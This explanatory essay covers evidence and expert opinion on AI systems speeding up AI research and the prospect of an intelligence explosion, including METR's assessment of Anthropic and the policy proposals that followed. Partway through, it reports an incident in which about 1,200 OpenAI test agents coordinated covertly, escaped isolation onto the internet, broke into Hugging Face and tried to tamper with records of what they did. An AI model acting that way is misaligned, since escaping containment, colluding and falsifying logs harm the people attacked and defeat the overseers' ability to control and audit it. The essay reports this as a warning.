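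METR tried to run a new randomised trial but had trouble recruiting developers and measuring their time. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It believed that AI sped up developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

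Even a reliable figure for productivity would have to be converted into a figure for pace. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

gain in pace = (gain in staff productivity)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, a productivity gain of 2.5 times raises the pace about 1.7 times. A gain of about 3.5 times doubles it, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would raise it 2.1 times. The exponents are a rough judgement, so the rule mainly shows that the pace should rise much less than productivity.

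### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's AI systems were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

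METR measured the pace with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared two slopes:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19.

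The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing all its evidence, METR settled on a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, though not all its staff agreed. It said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80% of the added pace came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, close to the 1.7 that follows from Kwa's estimate of productivity.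 The first calculation is based on benchmark scores and the second on lines of code, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring. However, both depend on figures from Anthropic, and METR's 80% is a judgement that nobody can derive from the published data.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on hidden evidence. For example, METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether the loop can continue, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in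 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had said in public and in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is well within the error of any of these measurements, so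 a rule that depends on whether the speedup has reached two can't work reliably.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Mowshowitz believes that the pace of capability growth has changed, but concedes that the scores of publicly released models would also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and growth at the old rate otherwise. A single cause, such as an unusually large model, can produce a jump that needn't be repeated, but a lasting change in slope is harder to explain that way. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible, because the later models also scored above the old trend. This is good evidence that the pace has changed, but it depends on models that only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators can test.

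The estimated speed-up also depends on the choice of company. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure is still above one, but anyone who picks the company that has sped up most will overestimate how much AI speeds up research in general.

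A more general weakness of benchmarks is that they consist mostly of well-specified tasks, which developers can train AI systems on directly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but is unsure how far it applies to more complex work. If AI systems now improve twice as fast on checkable tasks but no faster at judgement, such as choosing research questions, the index will still show a twofold speed-up.

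Revenue might avoid this problem, since customers pay for useful work, not test scores. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But combined revenue can grow faster even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A combined benchmark index could mislead in the same way if a fast-improving company came to supply more of the models in it.

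### What a speed-up of two implies

If METR is right, AI systems have measurably sped up the development of better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement with people in the loop is then already under way at one company, with a larger effect than AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time. That would refute the objection that AI assistance is too minor to matter to the pace of research.

The effect on software may be even more than a doubling, because progress on the index comes from both growing compute and better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace, and compute kept growing at the same rate. For the total pace to double, progress from better methods would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total pace. But a quarter of the new pace would still come from growing compute. Although METR ruled out *faster* growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, compute was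 still growing, and a software intelligence explosion has to continue when compute stops growing.

A doubling can also occur without the growth exponent p being above 1. If AI takes over a batch of routine tasks, the constant k in the growth equation rises once, and growth continues at a new, higher rate.

METR's assessment compares two periods, which gives one change in pace. Many futures begin with the same change. Setting the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 2:

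| What happens to the pace | Next year | Year after | Third year | Old-pace years of progress in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each increase is half the last | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.875 | 8.1 |
| It doubles every year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |

Only the last row resembles an intelligence explosion. To tell the rows apart, researchers need to know how much each further gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues use this quantity in their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and a single speed-up figure doesn't supply it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that the evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

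Some commentators extend the trend anyway. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. The tasks that Claude leads now were presumably easier to hand over, and the remaining ones include choosing what to work on, where AI systems did worst in the tests of judgement. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI soon could.

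## How computer scientists' view of the hypothesis has changed

For most of the hypothesis's history, computer scientists had no measurements like METR's to argue about, and few of them discussed the idea. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that academics had largely ignored Good's argument, although Good was an eminent academic, and thought they might have been put off because it seemed speculative. People debated it on internet forums and in popular books instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most AI researchers want to build useful artefacts. In the 1980s, an engineer could make an expert system configure computers correctly without an opinion on what a far more intelligent machine might design.

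### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman of Cornell University, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sheila McIlraith and the textbook author Alan Mackworth. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, and then most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes.

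*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report on the panel's findings. One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, which the report describes as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The report records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. Other panellists worked on those problems, including privacy and the chance that criminals would use AI in computer viruses.

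The interim report gives little of the explanation that the subgroup wanted to share. The closest it comes to a reason is the pace of the field. In 1975 biologists had just learned to alter genetic material and needed to act quickly, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. That was a fair reason to expect no explosion soon. But Good's argument concerns what would happen once a machine could design well, and Horvitz and Selman do not say which step of it the panel rejected. The report offers no argument like Walsh's later one, which cited diminishing gains and hard problems.

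Some panellists also recommended that researchers define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence, because technical work would probably clarify how likely each was and what risks it carried. Ord did much of this sorting seventeen years later in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separating singular growth from growth that is merely very fast and from improvement that fizzles out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, also treats sustained acceleration as an open technical question. It proposes studying the gains from each generation together with the time and resources it takes, and whether the gains carry over to other fields.

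### A change of mood by about 2014

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that had to be given a description of their surroundings. Selman said that even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, drove "blind". Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect them to the older programs. The networks' core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Selman counted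 this as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been the obstacle. Many researchers had moved away from neural networks, and Selman admitted that the field had not predicted their success.

None of these reasons involves machines designing machines. Progress in perception made human-level AI seem closer, which supports Chalmers's equivalence premise, but it is little evidence that each later machine could build a better one. Selman was also unsure how far the progress would go. He gave the example of a ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where a reader has to know that "it" means the table. Such puzzles are no longer a serious obstacle. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their capability scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark made up of these puzzles, and leading models are now far above zero.

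Selman found no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could protect people by containing their experiments and banning a few of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because driverless cars need it too. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as separate programs that monitor a system as it runs.

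### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

By 2025 researchers could ask their colleagues about machines that do AI research without having to explain why the subject mattered. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 accepted. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Each spoke for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. The study reports these views among them:

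| View | Participants, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| Technical constraints cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Compute could limit progress | 11 |
| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

The first two rows add up to 36, so at least 11 people must have considered automated AI research a severe risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive growth. Many saw it as a risk that would amplify all the others, which requires only faster progress, not an explosion.

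The figures do not show what AI researchers in general believe. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people interested in the subject were more likely to accept. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. One author, working alone, sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. The figures also cannot safely be compared with those from 2009, because the AAAI chose its panel for prominence in the field rather than for an interest in self-improvement.

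In the sample, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants on both sides explained this partly by culture. One said that academics risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they bring up an intelligence explosion. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged such discussions, and that watching models improve had made them distrust arguments about what models would never do. They also said that strong believers often leave academia for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

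Company researchers have better evidence because they use models before the public sees them, but people who use a tool can misjudge how much it helps them. In METR's early trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Participants also named results that would change their minds, and some of those results have since appeared. One company researcher was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon, which was perhaps five doublings away, or 20 months at the researcher's assumed rate of four months per doubling. By the following spring, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, less than one and a half doublings short of that. Others wanted an existence proof, such as an AI system discovering a new algorithm, and several such algorithms appeared in late 2026. A PhD student set a harder test, in which an AI system would have to propose a new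 approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. This tests the ability to have a good idea and recognise it, which many participants expected to be the hardest part of research to automate.

### Why the same evidence divides experts

A month before the first of those interviews, CSET brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half behind closed doors. Most of those with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. CSET's report, published in January 2026, describes four:

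| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Eventually all of AI R&D | Gains compound, and AI's boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold |
| Fizzle | A growing share | Research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Certain tasks only | The remaining tasks hold it to a manageable pace |
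| Expanding pie | Many tasks, while people keep finding new ones that AI cannot do | It may be very fast, but people stay central |

In 2025, AI systems struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more programming, the second person expects faster progress on the remaining tasks. The first thinks programming was unusually easy to describe and check, so success there only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. CSET concludes that each side can explain away contrary evidence, and that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

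That conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because the four pictures lead to different predictions. If the pie is expanding, researchers should keep taking up kinds of work that hardly existed before, and CSET suggests tracking this. OpenAI's figures show which tasks its agents took over during 2026, but a company would also have to record what its researchers did with the time they saved.

Workshop participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect other fields. Some thought it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, or long series of real experiments, before it had much effect there. In that case, the delay between automation inside the companies and its effects outside would give governments time to respond. Despite these disagreements, participants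 broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for it, whereas the AAAI subgroup had wanted to reassure the public.

### The statement of September 2026

Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI R&D reviews the evidence and also sets out the position of 22 people. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Two others, Eric Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, had sat on the AAAI panel.

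Chan and colleagues' central claim is that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported for Axios that such systems "will" create one, a stronger claim than the paper makes. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, although newer systems are probably approaching it. They argue for urgent preparation because the stakes are high and there may be little time to act once an explosion begins.

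The paper describes three dangers. Threats could arrive faster than defences, as with a new virus, which spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A state or company could turn a small lead into a decisive one, so that no other institution could hold it in check. And people could lose control of the research. As a warning, the paper cites an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can escape the limits of a test, but it does not show a system corrupting its successor, which the paper treats as a more serious danger.

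Chan and colleagues ask policymakers for three things:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report standard figures to governments and auditors, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers.
- **Ways to steer and constrain an explosion.** Governments might set safety conditions for continued development, limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or prepare to pause particular work in data centres.
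- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans, use AI to respond faster themselves, and build legal safeguards and medical defences that take years to set up.

They also acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers. A badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

The two names from the AAAI panel are weak evidence of a change of mind. The 2009 report recorded the panel's overall mood, not each member's opinion, so Horvitz and McIlraith may not have shared the scepticism. Both reports also called for more study. The advice to the public has clearly changed, from reassurance to urgent preparation. The 22 are not a representative sample of the field, since several had argued for years that an explosion was plausible, and some work for companies that are trying to automate their research.

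Some researchers go further than the joint statement. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reluctantly estimates at least a 60% chance that AI R&D will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Clark's forecast concerns automation, so it could come true without an intelligence explosion. Christiano's forecast will be easier to check than most because its period ends in late 2027.

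### Computer scientists who remain doubtful

Doubt about the hypothesis is still common among people who build and study AI systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, says the sceptical position is "not a fringe" and credits it with the strongest formal results in the literature. The survey sums up the position in three claims. The first is that models that train on their own output with no outside check get worse. The second is that, even with such a check, limits on compute and physics may prevent faster-than-exponential growth. The third is that current systems lack the abilities most likely to drive an explosion, such as choosing a good research problem. But the survey adds that none of this limits how much AI could achieve under human direction, with each improvement building on the last.

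The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to the conclusions people drew from Anthropic's chart of its automated research. He argues that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. He treats recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as further steps beyond these. His main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster.

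He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify as a task. People would still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks, so a company could automate every task on its list and still depend on them.

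METR's later estimate bears on one link in this chain, because it suggests that automation has sped up progress at one company, at least on well-specified tasks. The later links remain uncertain. Narayanan's point about work between tasks is also hard to refute with Anthropic's index, which is built from a list of tasks and omits any work not on it.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, accepts that self-improvement is real. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger gain than the last and no efficiency is lost. He expects friction to prevent all of this. An agent can improve a single score, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging one another. By his estimate, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially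 if the model must not get worse at everything else. In PostTrainBench, the agent that beat Google's version of a small model had trained its own version for a single skill.

Lambert's broader evidence is weaker. He quotes an argument that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, so innovation must have diminishing returns. Research on computer chips also had diminishing returns, but chip density still doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. He also predicts that progress will be "more linear than exponential", but that depends on how progress is measured. The best models' benchmark scores have risen linearly while their time horizons have grown exponentially.

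In *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train new models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and calls full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Figures from Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of the research work but did none of it alone, could support either view.

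### Goals, thresholds and proposed laws

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 discussed self-improvement in three sentences. OpenAI has now set a deadline of March 2028 for achieving it, in the form of what CSET quotes as a "true automated AI researcher". Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune, some include any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean only AI that does the whole job by itself. Companies have used AI to help improve models for years, but nobody has yet reported an AI that does the whole job.

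Several companies now have safety policies that require stronger precautions once AI systems reach a certain level of ability at automating AI R&D, though CSET calls these policies nascent. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its public share offering, that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the announcement adds no new measurement to METR's.

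Salvaggio points out that METR's report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and he describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. A company selling shares has a reason to encourage belief in rapid progress. But METR had criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, and a company interested only in impressing investors would be unlikely to understate it. Anthropic has also written that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

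Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Chan and colleagues had suggested that governments require something similar, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a model. Unlike under that model, an AI company can still remove confidential information from what its evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

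Other proposals would restrict the loop itself. In 2024 a group of scientists meeting in Beijing, including Hinton and Bengio, declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Field and colleagues asked their participants about such "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, and found them divided. Supporters valued a simple rule that is hard to manipulate. Critics raised these objections:

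- A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. One participant noted that even a compiler's optimisations could count as self-improvement.
- Checking compliance could require intrusive surveillance.
- A limit set too early would block useful work, and one set too late would be pointless.

Events partly support the timing objection. A rule from 2024 that declared an emergency once AI wrote most of a company's code would have been triggered by 2026, when people still directed the research. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI does, although only five clearly preferred them to fixed limits.

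In September 2026 several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed it in November with a plan for legislation, which includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next. In the growth models, such a wait would set a legal minimum for the generation time, which would rule out singular growth but still allow four to six generations a year. If each generation doubled capability, capability would grow at least sixteenfold a year, so the wait would help mainly by giving people time to test each model before it helps build another. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

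A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI systems already in use. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

Even some people who doubt that an explosion is near see merit in a narrow ban. Narayanan considers a fully closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than superintelligence or a company's compute use, because people lose their chance to intervene once the loop can run without them. Legislators would still have to decide how much human involvement keeps a loop open. A law against fully autonomous self-improvement would not have prohibited anything Anthropic reported doing in August 2026, while a law against any contribution by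 AI would prohibit the coding assistants most AI engineers use every day.
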